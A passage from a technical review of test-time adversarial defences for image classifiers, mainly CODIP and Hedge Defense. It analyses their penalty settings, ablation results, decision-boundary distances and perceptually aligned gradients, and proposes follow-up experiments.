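The published values of γ are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. Blau and colleagues list values from 200 to 400 for their CIFAR-10 networks and from 3,000 to 6,000 for ImageNet. Leaving the image unchanged gives an objective value of L(x, i), and the best T cannot give a higher one, so γ‖T‖² is at most L(x, i). For a class with a confidence of one in a thousand, L is 6.9. With γ = 300, the best change would have a size of at most 0.15, less than a third of the smaller ℓ2 attack budget on CIFAR-10. A change that small could hardly undo the attack, let alone make the image look like another class. On ImageNet, with γ = 3,000, the limit would be 0.05, but the distances printed under the paper's example photographs go up to 13.78.

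The most likely explanation is that the CODIP code averages the squared change over all pixel values instead of summing it, as common squared-error functions do by default. On CIFAR-10, averaging divides γ by 3,072, so a γ of 300 becomes about 0.1 and the limit rises from 0.15 to 8.4. On ImageNet, it divides γ by 150,528, and the limit for the same loss becomes 13 to 19, depending on the network. These limits match the published distances in order of magnitude.

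This is an inference, since neither paper's formula includes an average. But the printed formulas don't match the code exactly anyway. The TETRA paper halves the penalty and the CODIP paper does not, yet for one CIFAR-10 network both papers report γ = 300 and accuracies that are identical to the second decimal. If the code averages over n pixel values, the stationary size under the CODIP formula becomes n‖∇L‖/(2γ). Within one data set, averaging only rescales γ, so the points above about flat and steep classes still apply.

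### Accuracy under attack

Blau and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the base classifier alone and then gave the resulting images to CODIP, because they considered an attack on the complete method computationally impossible. Each table cell gives the base classifier's accuracy, then CODIP's. The larger ℓ2 budget is 1.0 on CIFAR and 6.0 on ImageNet, and the ImageNet rows use a faster version that considers only 20 classes per image.

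| Data set and network | Budget in training | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | Larger ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ℓ2 0.5 | 90.83 → 87.40% | 29.04 → 51.66% | 36.21 → 59.82% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 91.09 → 88.18% | 65.88 → 72.02% | 27.21 → 49.21% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 69.15 → 59.83% | 36.90 → 44.66% | 17.20 → 37.02% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | ℓ2 3.0 | 66.91 → 63.27% | 6.19 → 25.23% | 12.85 → 38.36% |
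| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 68.41 → 60.44% | 12.84 → 25.44% | 0.21 → 4.24% |

These are large gains for a method that does not change the network's constants, and they also appear outside the ResNet family. Under the ℓ2 attack of 6.0, CODIP raised the accuracy of XCiT-S, a transformer-based design, from 14.50% to 27.50% on ImageNet and from 23.20% to 45.70% on Flowers, a collection of flower photographs.

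CODIP's largest gains come when the attack differs in norm or size from the one used in training. On attacks that match the training budget, the gains on CIFAR-10 are between 6 and 10 percentage points. This is partly because a network that already resists an attack makes fewer errors for the rule to correct. But a high error rate doesn't guarantee a large gain. The ImageNet network trained for ℓ∞ gets almost every image wrong under the ℓ2 attack of 6.0, and CODIP corrects only about 4% of them. A network of the same design trained for ℓ2 gains more than 25 points under the same attack.

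On ImageNet, Blau and colleagues tested two ResNet designs, each trained once for ℓ2 and once for ℓ∞, against four attacks. The ℓ2-trained version gained more from CODIP in all eight comparisons, including those with ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, a WideResNet-28-10 trained for ℓ∞ gained more than its ℓ2-trained counterpart under three of the four attacks, which makes it hard to attribute the ImageNet result to CODIP's use of ℓ2 distance.

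### The cost on clean images

CODIP lowers clean accuracy on every network in the comparison, by 2.3 to 3.6 points on CIFAR-10, 7.2 to 9.3 points on CIFAR-100, and 1.9 to 8.0 points on ImageNet.

These losses show that the shortest distance does not always identify the true class, even when no one has attacked the image. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 drops from 69.15% to 59.83%, so the network labels at least 932 of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly even though their shortest distance belongs to a wrong class.

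Whether CODIP improves overall accuracy depends on how often inputs are attacked. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 in the table, CODIP gains 22.6 points on images attacked with ℓ∞ 8/255 and loses 3.4 on clean ones, so overall accuracy improves if more than about 13% of inputs are attacked. For the CIFAR-100 network, it gains 7.8 points under the same attack and loses 9.3 on clean images, so more than about 55% of inputs would have to be attacked for overall accuracy to improve.

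### Changing the penalty

To see which parts of the method matter, Blau, Ganz and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification*, varied its settings on one CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-28-10 trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. The main results for this network at the same settings differ by up to 0.6 points from those in the ablation, so very small differences mean little. With α = 0.1 and 30 steps, changing γ gave these accuracies, in percent:

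| Images | Base classifier | γ = 10 | γ = 100 | γ = 300 | γ = 500 | γ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 87.33 | 34.01 | 81.33 | 84.86 | 84.58 | 79.47 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 60.77 | 33.84 | 67.13 | 66.96 | 66.08 | 63.63 |
| ℓ∞ 16/255 | 25.44 | 29.76 | 38.47 | 35.15 | 32.78 | 29.80 |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 66.72 | 35.29 | 74.02 | 74.84 | 73.94 | 69.46 |
| ℓ2 1.0 | 35.01 | 41.65 | 57.05 | 53.32 | 49.42 | 42.41 |

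The rule classifies 34.01% of clean images correctly when the penalty strength is set to 10, and 84.86% when it is set to 300. If shortness alone identified the true class, this setting would matter much less.

One plausible cause of the collapse is the step limit. Thirty moves of 0.1 can carry an image at most 3.0 from where it started. If the code averages the penalty, γ = 10 corresponds to about 0.003 in the printed formula, and at a distance of 3.0 a cross-entropy gradient of only 0.02 would outweigh the penalty. Because every move has full length, even a search toward a class to which the network already gives a high probability keeps moving the image away from its starting point. Most classes may then end near 3.0, where the remaining differences depend on how much each path bends and how many pixels reach the limit of their range, neither of which has much to do with the image's true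 class. The accuracies are consistent with this explanation, because at γ = 10 the rule is right more often on images attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 than on clean ones.

Blau and colleagues give a different reason for needing the penalty, which is that without it an image of a cat can turn into a different cat. If the step limit causes the lower accuracy at γ = 10, more steps should restore it, because the searches could continue until the penalty stops them at different distances. If the cause is images drifting to other members of the class, more steps should help little or reduce accuracy further. The ablation varies the number of steps only at γ = 300, so it can't show which explanation is right.

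At the other end of the table, a strong penalty keeps every search close to the input. The stationary formula then reduces to ‖∇L(x, i)‖/(2γ), with the gradient measured at the input, and the rule picks the class whose loss is least steep there. If the classes respond equally strongly, that is the class with the highest confidence, which is the base classifier's answer. As expected, robust accuracy falls toward the base classifier's as γ rises from 300 to 1,000. But clean accuracy drops from 84.86% to 79.47%, further from the base classifier's 87.33%. Some of this drop may occur because the classes respond unequally, and some because the fixed step is too coarse to settle on a very short T.

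### Step count and step size

With γ = 300, clean accuracy was 70.28% after ten steps and 84.86% after thirty. Using 50 or 100 steps changed clean accuracy by at most 0.02 points and each attacked result by at most 0.13, so the order of the leading classes has mostly settled by step 30. The poor result for ten steps is also more evidence for the averaged penalty. If the best T were never longer than about 0.15, ten steps of 0.1 would be ample, since they can cover a distance of 1.0.

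When the network is already confident of a class, a constant step length makes the search for that class oscillate. The gradient at the start is tiny but not zero, so the first step moves the image a full α away. The penalty is then the stronger force, and the second step returns the image almost exactly to where it began. This repeats until the steps run out, so the recorded distance is close to zero after 30 steps but would be close to α after 31. The ablation uses only even step counts (10, 30, 50 and 100), so we can't tell from it whether this matters. It probably doesn't with α = 0.1, but the published step sizes on ImageNet are 1.0 and 6.0, large enough for one extra step to rank the true class behind its neighbours.

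Blau and colleagues recommend that users choose α according to their priorities, with larger steps favouring robust accuracy and smaller ones favouring clean accuracy. On the ablation network, this trade-off holds over part of the range. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 improves accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 16/255 from 35.15% to 39.11% and lowers clean accuracy from 84.86% to 82.14%. At α = 1.0, both are lower than at 0.1, with 32.39% under attack and 73.78% on clean images. At α = 0.05, clean accuracy is 82.96% after 30 steps and 84.86% after 100, the same as at α = 0.1.

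### Pixel distance or perceptual distance

The motivating story is about visible changes, and ℓ2 is a crude measure of those. A slight shift in brightness across the whole picture can be larger in ℓ2 than a small, conspicuous beak. Blau and colleagues therefore tried replacing ℓ2 in the final comparison with LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network's internal features to estimate how different two images look to people. On the ablation network, in percent:

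| Distance | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 84.86 | 66.96 | 35.15 | 74.84 | 53.32 |
| LPIPS | 80.97 | 66.49 | 33.54 | 74.73 | 59.25 |

They conclude that ℓ2 suits the method better. ℓ2 scores higher in four of the five columns, but LPIPS is ahead by almost six points in the last. The two rows also use different settings, α = 0.1 and γ = 300 for ℓ2 and α = 1.5 and γ = 400 for LPIPS, so they compare different transformed images as well as different distance measures.

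In the TETRA paper, Blau and colleagues also report results for ℓ1, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Across four networks and five test conditions, the ℓ1 and LPIPS accuracies are identical to the hundredth of a percent in 17 of 20 cases. On 10,000 test images, that means the same number of correct answers. ℓ1 adds up pixel changes and LPIPS compares learned features, so this much agreement is very unlikely unless something went wrong in the code or the table. Until someone repeats the test, it is weak evidence about whether perceptual distance would make a better rule.

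### Searching only the likeliest classes

Searching toward every class is slow. Thirty steps for each of ten classes means 300 gradient computations per image. Blau and colleagues found that CODIP took 126 to 240 times as long as the base classifier on CIFAR-10, and over 1,000 times as long on CIFAR-100. The top-k version runs the base classifier once, keeps the k classes with the highest confidence, and searches only toward those. With k = 10, the CIFAR-100 factors fell to 123 and 246. Only this version is feasible on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

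Dropping 90 of the 100 classes also made the method more accurate. On the two CIFAR-100 networks, the top-10 version beat the full one in eight of ten comparisons, and clean accuracy rose from 55.18% to 57.95% and from 59.83% to 62.47%. Both versions used the same α and γ, so they can disagree only when the full version chooses a class outside the ten most likely. The first network's gain in clean accuracy therefore implies that, for at least 277 clean images, the shortest distance was to a wrong class that the network ranked eleventh or lower.

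Blau and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of "less relevant or noisy class transformations". The unreachable frog in the toy classifier may be an example of such noise: the network hardly responds to that class, and the search stops early and records a small distance. Nobody has published the gradients for those 277 images, so this remains a guess. In the linear examples, the nearest class could have a low logit, which was a reason to measure the distance to every class. That reasoning holds for true distances, but CODIP's measured distance can be small only because the search stopped early, and filtering by confidence removes some of those cases.

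The filter can go surprisingly far. On the CIFAR-10 ablation network, Blau and colleagues tried k = 2, so that the rule only had to choose between the base classifier's first and second choices:

| Version | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base classifier | 87.33% | 60.77% | 25.44% | 66.72% | 35.01% |
| k = 2 | 86.37% | 66.45% | 32.70% | 73.98% | 49.67% |
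| k = 5 | 85.79% | 67.12% | 34.72% | 75.14% | 53.30% |
| all ten classes | 84.86% | 66.96% | 35.15% | 74.84% | 53.32% |

With the top two classes, the method keeps between 75% and 92% of its improvement under attack and loses only one point of clean accuracy. Most of CODIP's benefit on this network therefore comes from replacing the top class with the runner-up, such as "dog" with "cat". Testing an unlikely class such as "frog" adds very little, since its low confidence already rules it out.

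A filter also limits accuracy, because the rule can't return a class that the filter has removed. When Blau and colleagues attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50, the true class was among the 20 most likely classes for only about 60% of the images. An adversary who knows about the filter can try to push the true class further down the list.

### Similar classes

The supplement includes two ImageNet photographs with the distance that CODIP measured to four classes each:

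| Photograph | True class | Similar class | Dissimilar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| salt shaker | 0.46 | vase, 3.60 | sunglass, 7.28; spoonbill, 11.78 |
| damselfly | 0.08 | dragonfly, 3.03 | necklace, 12.68; mixing bowl, 13.78 |

As hoped, a salt shaker needs less alteration to pass for a vase than for a spoonbill, a large wading bird, and Blau and colleagues take the figure as support for their assumption. But these are two clean photographs, chosen as illustrations, and no attack has moved them toward a wrong class. For a clean image that the network labels confidently, the method almost guarantees that the distance to the true class is close to zero.

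The numbers for the vase and the dragonfly are more informative. The gap between the true class and the similar one is 3.14 for the salt shaker and 2.95 for the damselfly. If CODIP's numbers were exact distances to confident sets, the 2ε condition would guarantee the right answer only against ℓ2 attacks smaller than about 1.6 and 1.5, roughly half the smaller ImageNet budget of 3.0. The spoonbill, with a gap of 11.32, would be safe up to 5.7. These thresholds are only rough because CODIP's numbers don't strictly obey the triangle inequality, but they correctly place the greater risk between similar classes. Blau and colleagues observe that similar classes need only minor changes, and an adversary can target one.

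ImageNet has many similar classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds, and CIFAR-100 has five kinds of tree. Similar classes could also help explain why the same WideResNet-70-16 design loses 9.3 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 2.9 on CIFAR-10. A breakdown of CODIP's errors by class would test this by showing whether it mistakes clean images for similar classes or for ones as remote as the spoonbill.

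## The same method on a normally trained network

The motivation for CODIP assumes a network whose gradients add visible features to an image. To check this, Blau and colleagues also ran the method on a WideResNet-28-10 trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table compares it with the adversarially trained ablation network of the same architecture, using the same CODIP settings for both (α = 0.05, γ = 300, 30 steps).

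| Images | Normal training: base | Normal training: CODIP | Adversarial training: base | Adversarial training: CODIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 95.26% | 93.04% | 87.33% | 82.96% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0% | 1.11% | 60.77% | 65.40% |
| ℓ∞ 16/255 | 0% | 1.12% | 25.44% | 33.29% |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 0% | 1.24% | 66.72% | 74.14% |
| ℓ2 1.0 | 0% | 1.10% | 35.01% | 52.74% |

On the normally trained network, CODIP correctly classifies a little over 1% of attacked images, while picking one of the ten classes at random would get 10% right. The distances are therefore biased toward a wrong class, most likely the one that the attack had already reached.

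The 93% on clean images is weak evidence for the shortest-distance assumption. When the network confidently predicts a class, the search toward that class ends close to where it began, no matter how near the other classes are.

### How near the wrong classes are

The 2ε condition guarantees that the rule is right, but an adversary can always make it fail if the confident set of some wrong class c begins less than ε from the clean image. The adversary can then move the image into that set, where the distance to c is zero and the rule returns c.

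If the network labels a clean image correctly and confidently, the outcome is therefore undetermined only when the nearest wrong confident set is between ε and 2ε from that image.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far away the wrong classes begin. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes a network mislabel each one. Then they searched for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on, up to 50 directions. They did this for two ResNet-50 networks, one with normal training and one with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Their results, converted from accuracies to counts, give the number of images out of 100 whose boundary is farther away than a given distance:

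| ℓ2 distance | Normal: nearest direction | Normal: tenth direction | Adversarial: nearest direction | Adversarial: tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

The distances are upper bounds, but they look accurate. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has the same clean accuracy, 90.83%, as the one in CODIP's main results, and is probably the same network. At a distance of 1.0, its accuracy is 36.33% under the search by Paiton and colleagues and 36.21% under AutoAttack.

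These are distances to the decision boundary, but the rule depends on confident sets, so the distances have to be roughly converted. If the correct logit leads the nearest wrong class by at least M on the clean image, and the lead shrinks at a steady rate along the path, then the lead reaches zero at the boundary and the wrong class leads by M within twice that distance. On the normally trained network, 98 of the 100 images have a boundary within 0.25, so for those images a wrong class should lead confidently within 0.5. That is the smallest ℓ2 budget in the ablation, and the other three attacks can move an image farther.

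By this estimate, an attack can succeed on nearly every image, which is consistent with the 1% in the ablation. The estimate ignores the other eight classes and comes from a different network. If the score falls faster past the boundary, as in the steep-slope example, the confident set is even closer.

Paiton and colleagues found all 50 perpendicular directions for every CIFAR-10 image, and between those directions the distance to the boundary usually grew slowly and smoothly. A normally trained network therefore has broad wrong regions right next to the image, and a short path to "frog" doesn't mean that the picture looks anything like a frog. The rule would work better if the wrong regions were thin slivers with no confident core, because it relabels such slivers.

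The type of training matters much more here than the design of the network. A normally trained WideResNet-70-16 had boundaries about as close as the ResNet-50's, although it is a much larger network. On MNIST all the distances are longer, but the contrast between normal and adversarial training is similar. At an ℓ2 distance of 2 along the nearest direction, the normally trained network keeps 1.8% accuracy and the adversarially trained one keeps 69.0%.

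### What adversarial training changes

Normal training lowers the loss at each training image and puts no direct constraint on what the network does at a distance of 0.1 from it. Adversarial training lowers the worst loss within the whole budget. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the true class, its worst value around an image limits what an adversary can reach. With a confidence threshold of 0.9:

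- If the worst loss is below 0.105, the network is more than 90% confident in the true class everywhere within the budget. No allowed attack can make the distance to the true class positive.
- If it is below 0.69, the true class keeps more than half the confidence, so no wrong decision region begins within the budget.
- If it is below 2.30, the true class keeps more than a tenth of the confidence. The network may mislabel an attacked image, but no wrong class can exceed 90%.

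The distance rule can help in the range from 0.69 to 2.30, where an attack can flip the label but can't reach a wrong confident set. Adversarial training penalises a confident mistake more than this outcome, because the loss at 1% confidence in the true class is 4.6, twice the loss at 10%. It can therefore push the wrong confident sets farther away than the wrong decision regions, which is when the rule corrects errors.

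These limits hold only for the norm and budget used in training, and on test images only as far as training generalises. Even where they hold, keeping confident sets more than ε away isn't enough to meet the 2ε condition. When the distance is between ε and 2ε, CODIP's successes on attacked images depend partly on where the attack happened to stop.

Adversarial training also flattens the boundaries, according to curvature measurements by Paiton and colleagues. A gradient search should measure the distance to a flatter boundary more easily, because the direction to the other class changes less along the way. But the two-class linear models, whose boundaries are perfectly flat, illustrate that flatness isn't enough to make the rule useful.

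Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually made the wrong labels along the 50 directions more varied. This is in some tension with CODIP's motivation, because if adversarial training made distance reflect resemblance, a few similar classes might be expected to dominate the neighbourhood of each image. The entropy of the wrong labels, which is higher when they are spread more evenly, rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer and from 1.56 to 1.97 for cats. It fell for birds and ships, and on the WideResNet it rose for only six of the ten classes. They conclude that nearby labels become less aligned with semantic proximity.

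That may be too strong, since entropy doesn't measure similarity. A deer surrounded by horses, dogs and cats would have a higher entropy than one surrounded only by frogs. But their example images also show that, on an adversarially trained network, a shorter change can alter what an image seems to show more than a longer one does. A change of size 1.12 makes one ship easy to mistake for a car at first glance, while a change of size 1.2 leaves a horse clearly recognizable.

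### Perceptually aligned gradients

The best-known evidence that adversarially trained networks have meaningful gradients comes from image synthesis. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained one ResNet-50 adversarially for each data set and used its gradients to generate images. To make a picture of a class, they sampled a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to that class, then ran a targeted attack toward the class within a large ℓ2 limit. This produced recognisable, varied pictures. The same procedure turned horses into zebras and apples into oranges.

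They also used it to fill in missing parts of photographs, by minimising the loss of the true class plus a penalty on changes outside the missing region. CODIP's objective is similar but penalises changes to the whole image.

On ImageNet, the pictures made by Santurkar and colleagues had an Inception Score of 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. This score is high when another classifier labels the pictures confidently and gives them varied labels. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and where lower is better, their pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to raise the confidence of other classifiers too. So even a strongly aligned path may contain changes that affect classifiers more than people.

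The changes that the gradients make to an image also depend on which features the network learned to use. Some classifiers trained to tell horses from zebras relied on the background, so using their gradients to translate images from one class to the other changed the background instead of the animal. A distance measured on such a network would reflect the background, such as the amount of savannah in the picture.

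Kaur and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a smoothed ResNet-50. With little smoothing noise, the attack scattered features of the target class across the image, while with more noise it tended to produce a single object. Attacking a normally trained network produced no coherent features, even at an ℓ2 change of 40.

A change of 40 is more than thirteen times CODIP's smaller ImageNet budget and almost three times the longest distance printed under its example photographs. The pictures are good evidence of where a long path leads, but they don't show that a path of length 2 toward a wrong class must add anything recognisable.

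### How direction affects distance

Realistic images occupy a thin part of pixel space, which researchers often describe as a curved surface, or manifold. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain alignment by how a network responds to changes along this surface and away from it. Let ρ be the share of the gradient's squared length that points away from the surface. They prove that, for very small random changes, ρ is low if and only if the network responds relatively little to changes off the surface.

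This gives alignment a direct effect on distance. Take the gradient of the logit lead over one wrong class, and let a be the length of its part along the surface and b the length of its part pointing away. If the lead shrinks linearly, then

shortest distance = lead / √(a² + b²)

shortest distance along the surface = lead / a

and the first is √(1 − ρ) times the second. With ρ = 0.99, the shortest path is a tenth as long as the shortest path that keeps the picture realistic. An adversary can use the short path, and so can CODIP's search. With ρ near zero the two paths coincide, and getting to "frog" requires a realistic change.

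If ρ were the same for every class, poor alignment would shrink all the distances equally and leave their order intact. But the adversary's budget would stay the same, so a budget that covers a small part of the distance to another class on an aligned network could cover all of it on an unaligned one.

Alignment alone doesn't determine the distance either. Doubling the whole gradient leaves ρ unchanged but halves the distance for the same logit lead. Robustness and alignment also don't always rise together. Srinivas and colleagues measured alignment by comparing a network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to make noisy pictures more realistic. They found good alignment at intermediate levels of robustness and poor alignment in networks that were barely or excessively robust.

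### Training for alignment directly

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether alignment can produce robustness. (Ganz and Elad also co-wrote CODIP.) They trained networks only on unaltered images and added a loss term that compared the gradient of each class's logit with a target direction. In the simplest versions, the target pointed from the image toward an example of the class or the class average. The best version took its targets from a diffusion model. The added term depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length.

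For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left these accuracies:

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 93.61% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| aligned with diffusion gradients | 78.56% | 55.39% | 30.43% | 23.97% |
| adversarial, ℓ2 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 18.81% | 19.63% |

This is strong evidence that training for alignment makes a network robust, though clean accuracy fell by 15 points. Even a crude target, the class average, gave 47.25% robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.5. Robustness also rose with the weight on the alignment term.

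The same result makes alignment hard to separate from margins (distances to wrong classes). A network that resists attacks of size 0.5 has no wrong region within 0.5 that the attacks could find, so training for alignment must also have increased the margins. Ganz and colleagues show this in a toy problem with two input values, where all the data lie on a straight line and clusters of the two classes alternate along it. Neighbouring cluster centres are about 44.7 apart, so a boundary that crosses the line midway between them would leave about 22.4 on either side, more than the attack budget of 15.

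In this example, normal training put the boundary close to the line of data, and accuracy under attack was zero. Training the gradients to point toward examples of the other class moved the boundary away from the data and raised accuracy under attack to 75.5%.

### Separating alignment from margin

Blau and colleagues attribute CODIP's transformation to perceptually aligned gradients and cite the ablation as support. But the two networks in the ablation also differ in their margins, and probably in how quickly they become confident past a boundary. The ablation shows that adversarial training matters to CODIP, but not which of these differences is responsible.

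The settings may also explain part of the gap. Paiton and colleagues measured typical boundary distances five to ten times shorter on the normally trained network. If all of a network's distances shrink by some factor, CODIP behaves the same way only if α shrinks by that factor and γ grows by its square. Here, γ would have to be 25 to 100 times larger. The ablation left γ at 300 and used a step of 0.05, about half the typical distance to the boundary. Better settings wouldn't help with an image that the attack has moved deep into a wrong confident set, but they might help with some of the others.

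A first experiment could therefore keep the two existing networks but attack each image with a budget of, say, 1.2 times its measured distance to the nearest boundary, so that every image faces an attack of the same relative size. It should also scale α and γ to each network's typical distances, with the final values chosen on separate images. If CODIP then works about as well on the normally trained network as on the other, that network's small margins explain most of the original failure. If CODIP still fails, the cause could be either alignment or the change in confidence past the boundary, so the experiment should also record how far past the boundary each confident set begins.

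A second experiment would vary alignment while holding the margins fixed. One set of networks could use the alignment training of Ganz and colleagues, and another could use a penalty on the length of the gradient, which can increase margins without specifying a direction. Ganz and colleagues say that earlier work with such penalties neither promoted nor exhibited aligned gradients. But Srinivas and colleagues found that networks with a gradient penalty can be relatively insensitive to changes off the surface, so the researchers would have to measure alignment rather than assume it is absent.

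They would also have to measure it on the right gradient. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

That 2026 paper cites it as a reason to take gradients from robust classifiers instead. The simplest such alteration adds the same function of the image, h(x), to every logit. This changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of h, but it doesn't change the confidences, so the decision regions and all the distances stay the same. The gradient of the cross-entropy, which CODIP's search follows, also stays the same. Pictures made by following a single logit could therefore look better or worse with no effect on CODIP. The relevant alignment is that of the cross-entropy gradient, or equivalently of the differences between logits.

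Comparing networks matched on clean accuracy, boundary distance and distance to the confident sets would show whether alignment helps apart from increasing the margins. It does if CODIP corrects more attacked images on the better-aligned networks, with the same loss of accuracy on clean images. If the gains are equal, alignment helps only by increasing the margins, and a defender could get the same benefit from any training method that keeps the wrong confident sets far enough away.

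## Hedge Defense: how far past the boundary an attack goes

Two attacks with the same budget can move an image very different distances past the decision boundary. Some attacks search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so they stop just past the boundary, where the true class is still close. Others use the whole budget to raise the loss. This can move the image deep into the wrong region, where the wrong class's confident set is much closer than the true class's.

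*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) exposed this difference with random noise. It then introduced Hedge Defense, a test-time defence that replaces the noise with a calculated change.

### Random noise on attacked images

The researchers attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They then added uniform noise of up to 8/255 to every value of each attacked image and ran the network on the result.

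| Attack | What the attack does | Accuracy before noise | Accuracy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | minimises the change | 0.04% | 84.37% |
| DeepFool | minimises the change | 0.83% | 74.57% |
| RayS | queries the network until it succeeds | 0.04% | 79.15% |
| Square | queries the network until it succeeds | 0.39% | 56.41% |
| Carlini and Wagner | maximises the wrong logit's lead within the budget | 0% | 15.97% |
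| APGD-CE | maximises the loss within the budget | 0% | 1.16% |
| PGD | maximises the loss within the budget | 0% | 0% |

The same noise lowers accuracy on clean images from 94.78% to 91.32%, so 84% accuracy after FAB is close to the most that noise could restore. RayS and Square work without gradients and need thousands of queries per image. Wu and colleagues explain that these attacks tend to stop at the first success to save queries, which also leaves the image near the boundary. The version of Carlini and Wagner's attack in the table uses the whole perturbation budget, unlike the minimal-change version used in Cao's digit experiment.

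Noise of this kind moves an image only slightly in any particular direction. Its ℓ2 size on a CIFAR-10 image is about 1.0, but in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of it is perpendicular to the line back to the clean image. The noise typically moves the image by about 0.02 along that line, while an attack that uses its full budget on every value has moved it by 1.74.

If the boundary were flat, symmetric noise would move an image on the wrong side back across it at most half the time. A recovery rate of 84% therefore means the boundary curves around the wrong region, and the true class fills most of the space near FAB's images. The wrong class fills practically all of the space near PGD's images.

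An attacked image can always be moved back to the true class, because the clean image is within the attack budget. How far the attack goes past the boundary affects how the distance back compares with the distance to the wrong class's confident set. In the gentle one-value classifier from earlier, the clean input is at 0, the boundary at 1 and the midpoint between the confident sets at 2.67. A minimal-change attack stops at about 1.01, which is 0.68 from the true class's confident set and 3.99 from the wrong one's. With the same classifier and clean input, an attack that uses its full budget of 2.8 ends 2.47 from the true class's confident set and 2.2 from the wrong one's, so the distance rule fails.

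The noise experiment shows that we can infer little about maximal-loss attacks from the results of minimal-change attacks, even on the same network. Like Cao's vote, it doesn't show which confident set is nearest.

### Raising the loss of every class

Hedge Defense doesn't know the true class, so it attacks all classes at once. Given an input x′, clean or attacked, it searches within a defensive radius for the image x″ that maximises

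L(x″, 1) + L(x″, 2) + … + L(x″, C),

where C is the number of classes and L is again the cross-entropy. It then returns the network's label for x″. In the main experiments, the search starts from a random point within 8/255 of the input in ℓ∞ and takes 20 gradient steps of 4/255.

If p is the network's list of confidences and u is the uniform list that gives every class 1/C, the sum equals

C · KL(u ‖ p) + C · ln C.

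KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists are equal and grows as they become more different. The second term is constant, so raising every class's loss is the same as moving the prediction away from uniform. Wu and colleagues suggest that this helps because attacks often leave the network with low confidence, and the move may restore the more confident predictions it makes on natural images.

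With two classes, this objective is close to the distance rule. The sum is lowest at 50% confidence and rises with confidence in either class, so its maximum within the radius is where the network is most confident, regardless of class. Hedge Defense therefore compares how much confidence an attack can reach in each class within a fixed distance, whereas the distance rule compares how far an attack must go to reach a fixed confidence.

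The search may not find that maximum. Suppose an adversary has moved the gentle classifier's input to 2, and the defensive radius is also 2. The greatest confidence within that radius is at 0, in the true class. But the sum rises in both directions from the boundary at 1, so small gradient steps from 2 lead to 4, deeper into the wrong class. The search recovers the true class only if its random start or a large step carries it across the boundary.

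With ten classes, most of the sum comes from low-probability classes. If a network gives "dog" 50%, "cat" 40% and the other eight classes 1.25% each, the sum is about 37. Raising "cat" to 90% and lowering "dog" to 5%, with the rest shared equally, increases the sum to about 44. Keeping the original dog-to-cat ratio and lowering the other eight classes to 0.1% each increases it to about 57. The objective therefore rewards lowering the probabilities of the other eight classes more than choosing between cat and dog. Whether the image ends up classified as a cat depends on how the logits move together.

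### Results by attack

On the normally trained network, Hedge Defense did no better than noise, with 84.29% against FAB and 0% against PGD. On adversarially trained networks it did better than noise against nearly every attack. These are the results for the strongest CIFAR-10 network, in percent:

| Attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | No defence | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean images) | 91.10 | 90.82 | 90.62 |
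| FAB | 66.70 | 78.82 | 82.28 |
| Square | 71.76 | 77.58 | 83.30 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 67.48 | 71.35 | 78.42 |
| PGD | 69.16 | 69.34 | 71.43 |
| AutoAttack | 66.16 | 67.76 | 72.66 |
| any of nine attacks | 66.15 | 66.24 | 68.61 |

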